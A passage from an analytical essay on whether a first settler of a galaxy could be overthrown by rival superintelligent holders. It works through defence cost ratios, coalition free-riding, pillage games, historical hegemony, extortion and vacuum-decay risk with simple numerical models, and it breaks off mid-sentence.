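A benefit of 5 units is large, however, at half of everything a small holder has. If removing the large holder only lets each rival stop guarding against it, the benefit depends on β. At β = 10, a small holder needs a guard of 0.5 units, so four of them would save 2 units in total, and the large holder's guard would rise only from 5 to 5.3 per cent. At β = 1, each would save 5 units, but defence takes a lot of resources at that ratio anyway. Rivals that can protect themselves with few resources gain little from removing a threat of conquest. They would also save less if they had to keep guarding against one another.

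Rivals would share larger benefits only if removing the holder ended something that a guard cannot stop. For example, the holder might be able to destroy its rivals' stars even though it could not capture them. A rival that thought it had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything this way would value the holder's removal at 5 units. Or the rivals might want to end something terrible that the holder was doing with its own stars. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk worried that nobody could fight a war to stop distant suffering of this kind.

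Even then, rivals cannot use more than they have. If all four hated the large holder enough to give up everything to destroy it, the large holder would need a βd of 40. At β = 10, that is a guard of 4 units, or 6.7 per cent of its holdings. Hatred is much more dangerous to a small holder. If the large holder were willing to use all 60 of its units to destroy a neighbour with 10, the neighbour would need a guard of 6, or 60 per cent of its holdings.

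### Overwhelming one site at a time

A holder spread over many star systems must divide its guard among them, so a coalition might send all its force to one. Suppose the large holder's 60 units are divided equally among 60 systems, β is 10, and each system has a guard of 0.05 units. A coalition with 40 units could overwhelm any one of them. To match the coalition at every system, the holder would need a guard of 4 units in each, or 240 in total, which is four times its total resources.

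If a holder guards each site in proportion to what an attacker could gain there, even a coalition with unlimited force cannot profit from attacking, although it can take any site. The holder therefore doesn't need to match the coalition's force. For example, a system worth 1 unit yields 0.5 to whoever captures it, and overcoming its guard uses up at least 0.5. Capturing any ten systems, or all 60, also uses up at least as much as it yields.

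That reply assumes that a large force loses as many units as a small one when it overcomes the same guard, but in some kinds of war it loses far fewer. In Lanchester's square law, a standard model of attrition, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. An attacking force A that meets a guard worth βd has √(A² − (βd)²) left. A coalition that sent 40 units against a guard worth 0.5 would lose about 0.003 units. It could take all 60 systems and lose less than one unit in total.

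The square law applies only if the survivors can fight again. An attacker cannot reuse a projectile, even if nobody shoots it down, or the energy in a laser beam. Ships could move on to another star, but would need more fuel and time. The law is therefore a poor guide to bombardment from another galaxy, but a better guide to fighting within a planetary system, or between neighbouring stars once an invader has somewhere to refuel.

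The holder's reply also fails if a site is worth more to the attacker than the resources in it. Suppose one system contains the sensors and lasers that protect 20 others, which have no guard of their own. If the holder guards that system as if it were worth 1 unit, an attacker can use 0.5 units to get past the lasers and then capture 10.5 units of resources. The holder can fix this by giving that system the guard the other 20 would have needed. But it must first know which sites others depend on, and it may not notice a flaw in shared software or a single source of spare parts until someone exploits it. Chokepoints like mountain passes should be rarer in space, since an attacker can usually fly around them.

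Captured industry is harder for the holder to deal with. If the attackers can build weapons in the first system they take, they can launch their next attack from nearby. Suppose this reduces β from 10 to 2. They break even on the first system, but then spend only 0.1 units on each of the other 59 and gain 0.5 from each. The whole campaign takes 6.4 units and captures 30, and even a single rival has enough resources to mount it. To deter it with guards alone, the holder would have to spend 25 per cent of its holdings, the share needed at β = 2. Alternatively, it could retake the first system before the attackers finish building there.

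Rivals can also stretch a holder's defences by attacking separately. *Colonel Blotto* games, in which each side divides a fixed force among several sites and the larger force wins each site, can model this. Suppose a holder has 10 units of effective force and must defend two fronts of equal value, each with several sites. One rival brings 10 units to the first front and another brings 1 unit to the second. If all three randomise the force they send to each site optimally, the holder's best split is 6.8 units on the first front and 3.2 on the second. On average, the strong rival then wins 66 per cent of its front and the weak one wins 16 per cent.

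Now the strong rival gives 1 unit to the weak one. The holder has to move another unit or so to the second front, and both rivals do better. The strong one wins 68 per cent and the weak one 24 per cent. *Strategic Coalitions in Networked Contest Games* (2024) calls such alliances "enemy-of-my-enemy" alliances and warns that in more complicated networks, a gift that helps both allies may not exist. These games can show which attacks rivals can win but not which are worth making, because forces in them have no use except fighting.

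### When one conquest pays for the next

A single aggressor might not need a coalition if it could grow by defeating its rivals one after another. *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) models this kind of expansion among neighbouring kingdoms. A randomly chosen ruler either keeps the peace or attacks neighbours in sequence, using all of the kingdom's resources. The winner takes all of the loser's resources and its borders, which may give it new neighbours to attack.

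The outcome depends on how strongly the odds favour the richer side. In the main example, the odds follow Tullock's formula with β = 1. If m is above 1, the richer side gains from a fight on average. With m = 2, a ruler with 60 units beats one with 10 about 97 per cent of the time and ends up with 68 units on average. It also does better to attack its rivals before they merge. In the galaxy with five holders, it has a 93 per cent chance of defeating all four small holders in turn, but only a 69 per cent chance of beating a single rival with 40 units.

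Whenever m is above 1 and there are at least three rulers, all of them attack as soon as they can, including the poorest. The poor ones don't wait because they expect someone to attack them sooner or later, and their enemies will only get bigger. The fighting ends when one ruler has everything that the network of borders connects.

If m is below 1, a fight favours the poorer side. With m = 0.5, a ruler with 10 units who attacks one with 60 ends up with about 20 on average. Rulers then prefer to wait while others fight, and peace can last because each fears that one war would lead to a fight to the finish. Peace is more likely to last when kingdoms are similar in size. A ruler who is rich enough becomes an "irresistible" prize, and the others fight until only one ruler is left. A first grabber that takes most of a galaxy risks becoming such a prize.

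Dziubiński and colleagues found no clear evidence on which kind of contest real wars resemble. They cite Clausewitz's view that an army twice the size of its opponent almost never lost, which would suggest a high m for European land battles around 1800. Nobody knows the value of m for wars in space.

In the basic model, victory is always profitable because war only moves resources from loser to winner. In a variation, every war destroys a fixed share of the two sides' combined resources. If that share is more than half, nobody fights. The ruler with 60 units would end up poorer after conquering one with 10 if war destroyed more than a seventh of their combined 70 units. Moderate losses can also create buffer states, which stand between two large powers and are too poor to be worth conquering. Buffer states probably would not work in space, where an attacker can go around them.

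The model also gives defenders no advantage, and adding one, β, quickly changes the result. With m = 2, the ruler with 60 units stops gaining from an all-out attack on a ruler with 10 once β is above about 2.45. With m = 0.5, β must reach 6 to stop a small ruler from staking everything on an attack against the large one. If all four small rulers staked everything together, a β of 1.5 would be enough to stop them, because they would have four times as much to lose but less than four times the chance of winning.

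The model's contiguity requirement is only partly met in space. Light and projectiles can reach any star in a galaxy, so every holder borders every other in the model's sense, though attacks from nearby are easier. On larger scales, the expansion of the universe eventually cuts distant regions off from each other, which would limit the size of an empire as seas and deserts did on Earth.

For a holder with billions of sites, the model's least realistic assumption is that one victory takes everything. Dziubiński and colleagues relax it in a 2019 revision, where the winner of a battle takes one piece of territory and a failed attacker loses the piece it attacked from. Territory may change hands for a long time, but if every kingdom borders every other, one ruler eventually holds everything, whatever the value of m. Gradual conquest therefore does not protect a first grabber. That protection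 would require an advantage for defenders or the destruction of resources in war, both of which this version still leaves out.

Growth might also provoke resistance. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) extends a bargaining model to show how taking territory can raise the risk of later conflict. But each conquest also removes a possible member of the opposing coalition. If the large holder absorbed one of its four rivals, it would have 70 units and face at most 30, and the guard it needs at β = 10 would fall from 5 to 4.3 per cent of its holdings.

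Large enough alliances can stop the snowball in the model. Dziubiński and colleagues let the other rulers pool their resources to defend any member under attack. When m is large and any ruler can join, one ruler conquers the rest only if it has more than half of all resources. The holder with 60 units has more than half, so its four rivals could not stop it at β = 1. They could stop it if β were above 1.5, since their 40 units would then count for more than 60.

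Geography can weaken such an alliance. Suppose nine kingdoms lie in a line, the middle one has 5 units, and the others have 1 each. The middle kingdom has only 38 per cent of the total, but it can conquer all the others if allies have to be neighbours, because the four kingdoms on each side together have only 4 units. Distance could have a similar effect in space. An ally 50,000 light years away cannot send help in time unless the attack lasts many thousands of years.

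The 2019 revision compares the model with the rise of the first Chinese empire. From 475 BC, seven states fought almost constantly, and for more than a century none eliminated another. Then the state of Qin reorganised its whole society for war. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered the other six, beginning with Han, which was weak and nearby, while staying on good terms with more distant states. Its first invasion of Chu, with 200,000 men against about 500,000, failed, but it succeeded the next year with 600,000.

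By the estimates the economists use, Qin had about 800,000 soldiers and its six rivals had 2.9 million between them. Qin was far short of the half their model requires to conquer a full alliance, but it won because it never had to fight all six at once. This is one case, which the economists chose because it fits, and ancient army sizes are uncertain.

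## Whether rivals would form a coalition and keep it together

Rivals of a first grabber could fail to fight together, as Qin's rivals did. Each would want the others to do the fighting, they might quarrel over what they captured, and a weak member might fear that its allies would attack it next.

### Who pays for the attack

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) discusses who would punish an aggressor that conquered an inhabited galaxy. Those holding nearby galaxies might all prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the punishment to someone else. Rivals of a first grabber have the same reason to leave the task of removing it to others if they only want to be rid of it.

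Suppose four rivals each value the large holder's removal at 5 units and expect to capture nothing. The holder has a guard of 0.2 units, β is 10, and the exponent m in Tullock's formula is 1. Acting as one agent, the rivals would spend 4.3 units and win 68 per cent of the time. If each decides for itself, it counts only its own 5 units of benefit, and together they spend 1.2 units and win 37 per cent of the time. Twenty rivals deciding separately would still spend only 1.2 units in total, and a guard of 0.5 units would deter any number of them. If the rivals acted as one, the holder would need a guard of 2 units to deter four of them and 10 units to deter 20.

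Free-riding is easier to overcome when the attack fails without everyone's help. If beating the guard takes 16 units of force, four rivals could each promise 4 on condition that the others do the same. A rival that held back would save 4 units and lose a benefit worth 5 units. But a rival that expects the others to do nothing should also do nothing, so the rivals still need some way to make their promises believable.

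A coalition can also make its members contribute by refusing a share of the captured stars to anyone who didn't fight, but it has to choose the sharing rule carefully. In the next table, the prize is 30 units, the holder's guard counts as 10 units of attacking force, and m is still 1.

| How four rivals decide | Total spent | Chance of winning | Combined expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| They act as one | 7.3 | 42% | 5.4 |
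| Each chooses its own spending, and they share the prize equally | 0 | No attack | 0 |
| Each chooses its own spending, and they share in proportion to it | 15.4 | 61% | 2.8 |

Equal shares make the coalition collapse, because a member that spends one more unit gets back only a quarter of what that unit wins. Proportional shares instead make members spend too much, because each is also competing with its allies for a larger share. This overspending wastes about half of what they could have gained.

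Niou and Zeigler, in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, find a similar effect in a model of enemies who ally against a common threat. Rivalry inside the alliance makes members commit more resources in advance and free-ride less, so the alliance is more likely to win. Rivalry also makes weaker members commit a larger proportion of their resources than stronger ones do, which contradicts the economist Mancur Olson's classic result that the biggest member of a group contributes more than its share. A holder therefore can't assume that rivals who distrust one another will fight badly.

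### Dividing the captured stars

Allies who expect to fight over the spoils have less reason to capture them. Suppose four allies would compete for 30 captured units, and the formula for spending in a race for unclaimed resources also applied to their fight. They would spend three quarters of the units fighting one another, leaving 7.5. The holder could deter their attack with a guard of 0.75 units, a quarter of what it would need against a single rival that could keep all 30 units.

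They could avoid this by deciding beforehand who gets which stars, but some coalitions cannot find a division that satisfies everyone. Suppose beating the holder takes 15 units of force. Any two of the four small rivals have enough, and would gain 15 units after subtracting what they used. If all four took part and shared equally, each would gain 3.75, but two of them could leave the others out and gain 7.5 each. One of the excluded rivals could then offer a member of the pair 10 to change partners and keep 5 for itself. No agreement ends this bidding, because the four rivals can split into two pairs, and either pair could demand the whole 15.

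An agreement is coalitionally stable if no group inside it could guarantee its members more by acting alone. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) applies this test to agents who cooperate without communicating, each reasoning that others like it will decide as it does. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a fair compromise, can fail the test even when some other division would pass. So even if superintelligences agreed on what was fair, some of them might do better by leaving.

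The problem disappears if the attack needs every member. Suppose the total prize is 50 units, because each rival also values the holder's removal at 5, and beating the guard takes 35. Three rivals have only 30 units, so all four must take part, and any division that leaves all four better off is stable. But each member can now stop the attack by refusing to join, so the holder has to win over only one of them.

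### The fear of being next

An agent might also stay out of a profitable attack because its allies would be strong enough to rob it afterwards. Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006) studies this with "pillage games", in which any coalition can always rob a less powerful one without losing anything. In the simplest version, a coalition's power is its members' total wealth. Defenders have no advantage, and war destroys nothing.

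Suppose three agents, A, B and C, share 100 units in such a world.

| A, B, C | Does it last? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 20, 20 | No | A can take everything |
| 40, 30, 30 | No | Any two can rob the third and end up with 50 each |
| 50, 30, 20 | No | B can rob C, leaving A and B with 50 each |
| 50, 25, 25 | Yes | Anyone who helped A grow would be next |
| 50, 50, 0 | Yes | Neither can beat the other |
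| 100, 0, 0 | Yes | Nobody has the power to challenge A |

Suppose A holds 50 units of resources and B and C hold 25 each. A and B could easily take C's units together, but A would want a share, and with more than 50 units it could then take everything B had. B would therefore refuse to join. For the same reason, B would defend C if A attacked alone, and their combined 50 units would match A's. B and C couldn't rob A either, since they would only equal its strength.

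*Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) restates Jordan's general result that in the divisions that last, each agent has everything, nothing, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. These divisions form a stable set, which means that robbery cannot turn one of them into another, and that from any other division, some robbery leads to one of them. The only ones safe from robbery even by agents who don't look ahead are those in which one agent has everything or two have half each.

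A first grabber with 60 units and four rivals with 10 each would take the rest. If it had 50 and they had 12.5 each, the division would last. If it had 40 and they had 15 each, the rivals could together take all 40 and finish with 25 each. That division would also last, so none of the rivals would need to fear the others.

Three rivals with 20 units each face a harder choice against a first grabber with 40. If they took all 40 units and shared them equally, each would have a third of the total, and two of them could then rob the other. Rivals that put survival first would prefer to take only 15 units, which would leave all four agents with 25. But the first grabber could also offer to help two of the rivals rob the third, after which it would have 50 units and they would have 25 each. Both outcomes would last, and the theory doesn't determine which coalition would form first, so the target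 may not be the largest holder.

These results depend on everyone knowing exactly how strong everyone else is. In the three-agent case, A is safe with exactly 50 units, but if it has 49.9, B and C can take them all. The results also depend on how power relates to wealth. *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) describes another of Jordan's versions, in which each member of a coalition adds a fixed amount of power as well as its wealth. If that amount were 10 units, the four small rivals would have a combined power of 80 against 70 for the holder with 60 units. A small ally might be this valuable if it had an independent base near the holder, or weapons that nobody else had thought of.

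Jung adds distance to the game by putting agents in separate regions and letting allies combine their power only where they meet. The completely safe divisions stay the same. With three agents, some new divisions also enter the stable set, such as 60, 20 and 20 when the two weak agents are in different regions. A, the agent with 60, can rob only one of them at a time, so it can't take everything in a single move. Jung considers such divisions implausible, because A would rob one and then the other. Once agents look ahead, the lasting divisions are the same with or without regions. But travel in this game uses no resources and always takes one move, so the result is weak evidence about fleets that need millions of years to arrive.

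### Buying safety

A threatened agent can sometimes survive by giving resources to one of its enemies. Suppose A has 40 units, and B and C, with 30 each, are about to take them all and split them equally. A could give B 20 units before the attack. B would then have 50, as much as it would have had after the war, and would have no reason to join C. A would keep 20 units instead of losing everything.

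C could still try to rob A, since C has 30 units and A has 20. But A could threaten to give its last 20 units to B, who would then be strong enough to take everything C had. If C believed the threat, it would leave A alone. B would have to leave A alone too, because C would come to A's defence. In Jordan's game, C would have robbed A before A could respond, so this kind of bargain depends on A having enough time to make the threat and carry it out.

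*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) models leaders who want resources but also want their countries to survive, and who consider what later conflicts each alliance would lead to. The paper distinguishes a system in which no nation's existence is in danger from one in which no nation's resources are in danger. A first grabber that gives up resources in exchange for safety may secure its existence but not its remaining resources. In the example, it survives but loses half of its holdings without a fight.

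### What cheap defence changes

Suppose robbery still uses up none of the winner's resources, but each unit of a defender's resources now counts as β units of attacking force. A holder with at least 1/(1 + β) of all resources can then be safe from everyone else combined.

| Cost ratio β | Smallest share safe from everyone else | Most equal holders that can all be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
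| 2 | 33% | 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 5 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 100 | 1% | 101 |

At β = 1, the table reproduces Jordan's result that two agents with half each are completely safe. At β = 10, all five holders in the galaxy are safe, because even a small holder's 10 units count as 100 in defence against the other 90. Agents no longer need an exact balance of power, so the initial division can survive whatever it is.

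In this calculation, a holder can use everything it has in an emergency. If attackers also lose what they spend, the s/β rule applies and a much smaller guard is enough.

When β is too low for a small holder to be safe alone, it might still be safe with one ally. At β = 4, two small holders in the galaxy could combine their defences so that their 20 units count as 80, equal to the other three holders' total. This assumes the two are close enough to help each other in time.

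When defence takes few resources, a coalition is also easier to hold together. Allies who can quickly fortify their shares of the captured stars have less reason to fight over them, and a weak member can help a strong one grow without expecting to be attacked next. In the division of 50, 25 and 25, B protected C because it feared A. If B can defend itself with a small guard, it no longer has to care what happens to C. A holder that neglects its own guard may therefore be in more danger than it would be if its neighbours had to defend it to save themselves.

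### How often states unite against the strongest

According to balance-of-power theory, a state that becomes too strong provokes others into opposing it. *Bandwagoning for Profit* contrasts this with "bandwagoning", in which states join the stronger side. A distant power can leave most conflicts alone if threatened states reliably unite, but if they bandwagon, a small local victory can quickly grow into a much larger one.

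Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, looked beyond modern Europe, the source of most earlier evidence for balancing. They compared eight cases covering more than 2,000 years, including the Greek cities' relations with Persia, the rise of Rome, and state systems in ancient India and East Asia, and found no general tendency for state systems to move towards balance. Eight cases are too few to estimate reliably how likely a coalition is to form, but they show that a common threat often fails to produce an effective one. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), which summarises a review of four books, also concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory, though a weaker version might hold.

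*Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013) explains why one state might dominate a region for centuries. In its model, societies compete for units of land, and at most one unit changes hands at a time. A society that has lost all its land rarely regains any from a powerful state, but once it has some, it has a good chance of taking more. Outsiders protected by mountains or sea weaken this pattern because they disrupt strong and weak societies alike, which reduces the strong ones' relative advantage. The state with the most military power holds all the land most of the time if outsiders are weak, but no single state tends to dominate if they are strong enough.

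They compare the model with long periods of history.

| Region | Period | Years covered | Share under one dominant state |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 221 BC to AD 2013 | 2,234 | 72% |
| Egypt | 2686 to 1069 BC | 1,617 | 87% |
| Persia | 550 BC to AD 651 | 1,201 | 84% |

India and Europe after the fall of Rome are the main exceptions. Levine and Modica argue that both had strong outsiders behind natural barriers. Britain's population was about 8 per cent of continental Europe's, and Scandinavia's had earlier been about 5 per cent. Central Asia had about 5 per cent of India's population, while Mongolia had less than half a per cent of China's.

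The figures in the table probably overstate how common domination was, because each period starts when one state has just taken control. Adding the two and a half centuries of war before Qin's victory would reduce China's share from 72 to about 64 per cent. Population is also a poor measure of how dangerous outsiders are, since the Mongols conquered all of China. Still, the model suggests that a first grabber should watch for a civilisation in a neighbouring galaxy, which might be beyond its reach yet able to send weapon designs to its rivals.

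Bilancini, Boncinelli and Marcos-Prieto (2024), in *Conflict initiation function shapes the evolution of persistent outcomes in group conflict*, give more weight to who starts wars than to who wins them. In each period, their model picks two groups at random, and one may attack the other with a small probability that depends on what each group has. Even the weakest attacker has some chance of gaining at least one unit, and a group that already has everything never attacks.

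In the model, if strong groups are more likely to attack weak ones, one group ends up with everything in the long run. If weak groups are more likely to attack strong ones, resources end up equally divided. If wealth makes no difference to who attacks, every division can occur. These results hold for almost any formula for who wins a war, because wars are very rare and any war might move resources in either direction.

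Rich holders might attract more attacks in space, since they have more to capture. Unless they defend themselves in proportion to their wealth, the model of Bilancini and colleagues would predict a slow movement towards equality. But in that model the odds of winning can affect how long these changes take. If defence takes few enough resources, the long-run outcome might not arrive before the stars burn out. The groups in the model also attack partly by chance, while a superintelligence would presumably start few wars that it expected to leave it worse off.

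History is a better guide to why coalitions fail than to whether conquest in space would be worthwhile. Most of the empires in these studies grew because armies could take land and use it, so their success doesn't show that an attacker could overcome a β of 10 or 100. The failure of threatened states to unite is more relevant, but whether it applies to superintelligences depends on the cause. Superintelligences would face the same temptation if each state wanted to leave the effort to others, but they might do much better if the states failed because their rulers were slow, badly informed or busy with enemies at home.

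### Whether superintelligences would coordinate better

States usually can't prove what they intend to do, but superintelligences might be able to show one another the software that controls their weapons, so each could check that the others would attack as promised. A conditional promise to fight would then be believable, which would solve much of the free-rider problem. The allies could also specify exactly who would get each captured star and what would happen if the war went badly.

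They might go further and build a shared successor, a new agent designed to pursue an agreed mixture of their goals. Each would hand over its part of the fleet, so no member would have a fleet left to rob the others with. The successor would fight the war, guard the captured stars and divide the benefits. Forethought thinks it will probably become possible to build provably secure AI systems with precisely limited tasks. It proposes putting an enforcer on every probe to prevent violations of a few universal rules, but similar systems could also hold a wartime coalition together.

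Distance makes a coalition harder to form and keep together. If two rivals were 50,000 light years apart, a proposal, a reply and a confirmation would take 150,000 years, during which the holder could strengthen its guard. Breaking an agreement would also be easier. In Forethought's example, someone on Earth agrees to use resources for a trading partner in Andromeda, who promises to do the same in return. If the partner cheats, the party on Earth finds out only after keeping its side of the bargain for 2 million years. An ally could likewise gain by secretly holding back half its fleet, and the others might not find out until their attack failed.

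Seeing an ally's software doesn't solve this problem, because the ally could show one program and run another. Forethought points out that computers doing very different things might look much the same from space. Allies could put inspectors in one another's factories, but the inspections would show a future rival what a surprise attack would need to destroy.

The members would also have to hand control to a shared successor without giving anyone a chance to cheat. If one member surrendered its weapons first, another might keep its own. Once the successor was in charge, a single flaw in it could give the holder control of the coalition's entire fleet. Forethought acknowledges a similar danger in its own proposal. If all the enforcers were identical, one bug could affect every settled system, but using many different designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty.

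The holder could also try to bribe members. In the example where all four rivals are needed and share the gains equally, each expects to gain 3.75 units, so offering one of them 4 units might be enough to stop the war. If the holder were 5 light years from that rival, they could reach a deal in about ten years. An ally 1,000 light years away would not hear of the deal for another thousand years.

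Bribery is a poor substitute for a guard, however. At β = 10, the holder could stop the same attack by adding 0.5 units to its guard, which would then match everything the four rivals had. Bribery takes even more resources when any two rivals could win together, because the holder would have to bribe three of the four with at least 7.5 units each. Adding 1.5 units to the guard would make that attack unprofitable. Bribes make most sense when an attack is coming before the holder can build more defences.

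A rival might also accept the bribe and attack anyway, unless it could prove that it would keep its word. Technology that let allies trust one another would therefore help the holder too, because the holder could use it to make separate deals with individual rivals that both sides could trust. The technology would probably help a coalition most when its members were close enough to check on one another and could complete their agreement before the holder knew about it. Rivals scattered across a galaxy would have much less of an advantage over states in forming and keeping a coalition, even if each was far more intelligent than any government.

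## Threats, bargains and enforcement

A guard protects a holder by making an attack use up more resources than it would gain. That does not help against an attacker that wants something other than resources, or one that can get resources just by threatening to attack. Some rivals might want the holder's stars destroyed. Others might threaten to destroy them unless the holder hands over resources, and a few might be able to ruin a whole region of space, including their own part of it.

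### Attackers that want destruction

Suppose a holder has 100 units of resources, half of which would survive a war, and β is 100 against an invasion. A guard of 0.5 units then deters anyone who wants to take the resources. A rival that wants to destroy them can rely on bombardment, where β might be only 2, because it does not have to slow down, occupy anything or leave anything usable. If destroying them is worth 10 units to the rival, the holder needs a guard of 5 units, ten times as much.

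A rival that spends resources on destruction might weaken relative to its neighbours as they grow, but it only needs enough resources for one successful attack. The threat of retaliation might deter an attacker that cares about its own stars, but not one that has no interest in surviving. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) gives the example of a superintelligence created to end suffering on an astronomical scale.

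### Extortion

An extortionist tries to convince a holder that it will destroy some of the holder's resources unless the holder meets its demand. Suppose a rival could melt Dyson swarms worth 20 units by using 1 unit on lasers, and it demands 10 units for leaving them alone. Firing the lasers would already be unprofitable for the rival, so defences that only make attacks unprofitable would not prevent the threat. If the holder believes the threat, it does better to hand over 10 units than to lose 20. Even a holder that nobody could ever conquer might lose a tenth of its resources this way.

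The holder has some reason to doubt the threat, because once it has refused, the rival would save a unit by doing nothing. A superintelligence might make its threat credible by handing its lasers to a system that fires automatically if no payment arrives. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes similar systems as a way to enforce treaties, because they would punish a cheat even when punishment no longer served any purpose.

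A rival could threaten a holder from another galaxy, but it would have trouble enforcing the deal. If a rival in Andromeda sends a demand by radio and a projectile at 90 per cent of the speed of light at the same moment, the demand arrives while the projectile still has 250,000 light years to go. The projectile can turn aside if it receives a signal that the holder agrees. Shipping resources between galaxies takes a lot of energy, so the holder would probably have to comply by using its own stars for something the rival values, which the rival could hardly check from Andromeda. Once the projectile had passed, the holder could stop complying. A neighbour 5 light years away could check much more easily.

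The holder can threaten to retaliate by building an automatic system of its own and announcing that the system will destroy 20 units of the rival's property if the swarms burn. As with any retaliation, the holder must be able to identify and reach the rival. An automatic system is also dangerous, because if neither side can switch its system off and one has misjudged the other, both lose their swarms.

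Refusing a demand might be better than meeting it. Suppose a rival must use 1 unit to build the equipment for a believable threat, whether or not it ever uses the equipment. If it demands 10 units, the threat is worth making only if the holder will give in more than one time in ten. Agents that only want resources should leave a holder alone if they know it never gives in. But they have to know this before they build the equipment, and a holder can lose a lot of resources establishing a reputation for refusing. If four rivals each demanded 10 units and threatened a different 20, meeting all the demands would take 40 units. Refusing would lose 20 units for each rival that carried out its threat, so it would be better only if fewer than two did.

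Refusal is also the wrong policy towards a rival that really wants the destruction. If the rival values the destruction at 10 units and would spend 1 unit on the attack, it expects to gain 9, so a payment of 10 leaves it better off and saves the holder 10. An extortionist therefore has a reason to pretend to be such a rival. A superintelligence that could rewrite its own goals might go further and become one.

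The holder can also disperse, so that each shot destroys less. If destroying 20 units of scattered habitats took 40 units of lasers, few rivals could spare the resources to make the threat. But if dispersing reduced the holder's output by a fifth, it would lose twice as much as the extortionist was demanding, so dispersing would make sense only if the holder expected more demands.

### Vacuum decay

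No guard could stop vacuum decay, and nobody knows whether agents could cause it. Empty space may be in a state called a false vacuum, which is stable against small disturbances although a state of lower energy exists. *Destroying the universe* (Binder, 2026) compares the decay of a false vacuum to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. A very small bubble of the lower-energy state disappears, because making its surface takes more energy than its interior releases. A bubble above a certain size would grow, and its wall would accelerate to nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, with almost no warning.

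Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* contrasts vacuum decay with disasters such as supernovae, which leave gas and dust that can form new stars. After vacuum decay, there would be nothing for anyone to rebuild with. The article calls a spontaneous decay wildly unlikely, but that doesn't settle how likely a deliberate one is.

The best-understood method would use the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that about 1,000 Higgs bosons, the particles of this field, could start the decay if they overlapped in one tiny region. According to Binder, this would take less than a kilojoule, not quite enough to warm a cup of water by one degree. But Strumia finds that high-energy collisions are about as unlikely to produce this arrangement as the vacuum is to decay by itself. The bosons would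 have to arrive together as a spherical wave moving inwards, and Binder sees no reliable way to make such a wave, even with arbitrarily powerful technology.

Very small black holes might also trigger the decay, though physicists disagree. A third possibility depends on a theory of quantum gravity that nobody has yet. Binder gives a rough probability for each.

| Method | Chance that physics allows it | Chance that an advanced civilisation could then do it | Combined |
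|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging Higgs bosons | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Small black holes acting on the Higgs field | 14% | 30% | 4% |
| Instability in quantum gravity | 80% | 20% | 16% |

The total is about 25 per cent, after allowing for overlap. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who thinks space favours defence put the chance at around 40 per cent, relying on what well-informed people had said. Stone gives 50 per cent for vacuum decay being a real danger. All three figures are informal guesses. The laws of physics permit a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but the observable universe contains far too little matter to make one. This is a counterexample to one argument for a high figure, which is that advanced technology should be able to bring about anything those laws permit.

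The method would determine who could make the threat. The Higgs method, as Binder describes it, needs a particle accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon, which someone with a single star system could build. In the galaxy with five holders, all five might be able to build one. Making small black holes with existing acceleration methods would take an accelerator nearly as long as the Milky Way's radius. Only the largest holder could hope to build one that long, and its neighbours would have thousands of years to notice.

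As a weapon, vacuum decay defeats nearly every defence. The attacker sets it off inside its own territory, so the holder has nothing to intercept. The threat of retaliation adds no deterrent, because the attack also destroys the attacker. Cheap defence makes the problem worse, because it stops the holder from conquering the attacker first. The holder can still refuse the attacker's demand. But if the attacker demands 10 of the holder's 100 units, and the holder thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that the attacker would carry out the threat, it would lose less on average by handing them over.

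### The number of agents who could do it

Stone thinks somebody will eventually set off a disaster of this kind. Even if each independent civilisation is very unlikely to do so, a settled galaxy might contain hundreds of thousands of them, and they have a very long time. If each has a one in a million chance per century, the chance that at least one of 100,000 does it is about 10 per cent in the first century and 63 per cent over ten centuries. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about 100 billion settled star systems, which would together face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century.

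The calculation is right if the disaster is possible, but adding agents does not make it possible. If Binder is right, there is a 75 per cent chance that no number of agents could trigger vacuum decay. The calculation also treats star systems as independent, but five superintelligences that keep firm control of their own territory make only five separate decisions, however many stars they hold.

Stone's list also includes strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact, and self-replicating machines that hunt down civilisations. Stone is certain that such machines are possible and puts the chance that they could destroy a galactic civilisation at 75 per cent. That seems high for a galaxy whose holders watch every useful piece of matter, since the machines would need somewhere to replicate. A commenter on Stone's post argues that a civilisation with a Dyson swarm is practically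 invulnerable unless we are very wrong about physics. That argument does not answer the threat of vacuum decay well, because the standard theory of particle physics implies that the vacuum is unstable if the theory holds at very high energies.

Dispersal offers some protection even here. Another commenter points out that probes moving apart at close to the speed of light could put some of civilisation permanently out of reach, though most of its value might still be lost. Binder models settlement spreading from one galaxy at the speed of light, where some galaxies trigger decay as soon as someone settles them. The expansion of the universe limits how far each bubble can travel. Working through the model gives these results:

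| Expected number of triggers | Share of settled galaxies that survive | Chance that the first galaxy survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 | 64% | 29% |
| 100 | 12% | 0.0004% |
| 1,000 | 1% | Practically zero |

The survivors are mostly at the frontier. The galaxy where settlement began is the most exposed, because bubbles from every direction have the most time to reach it. A first grabber is therefore most likely to lose its oldest holdings this way, even though they would be the hardest to conquer.

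### Bargaining instead of fighting

War uses up resources, so two sides that agree on how a war would go can both do better by making a deal. The attacker will not accept less than it expects to gain by fighting, and the holder will not give up more than it expects to lose in a war.

Suppose a holder has 100 units, the prize V is 50, and one rival has plenty to spend. With m = 1 in Tullock's formula, and βd less than V, the rival's best attack yields an average profit of

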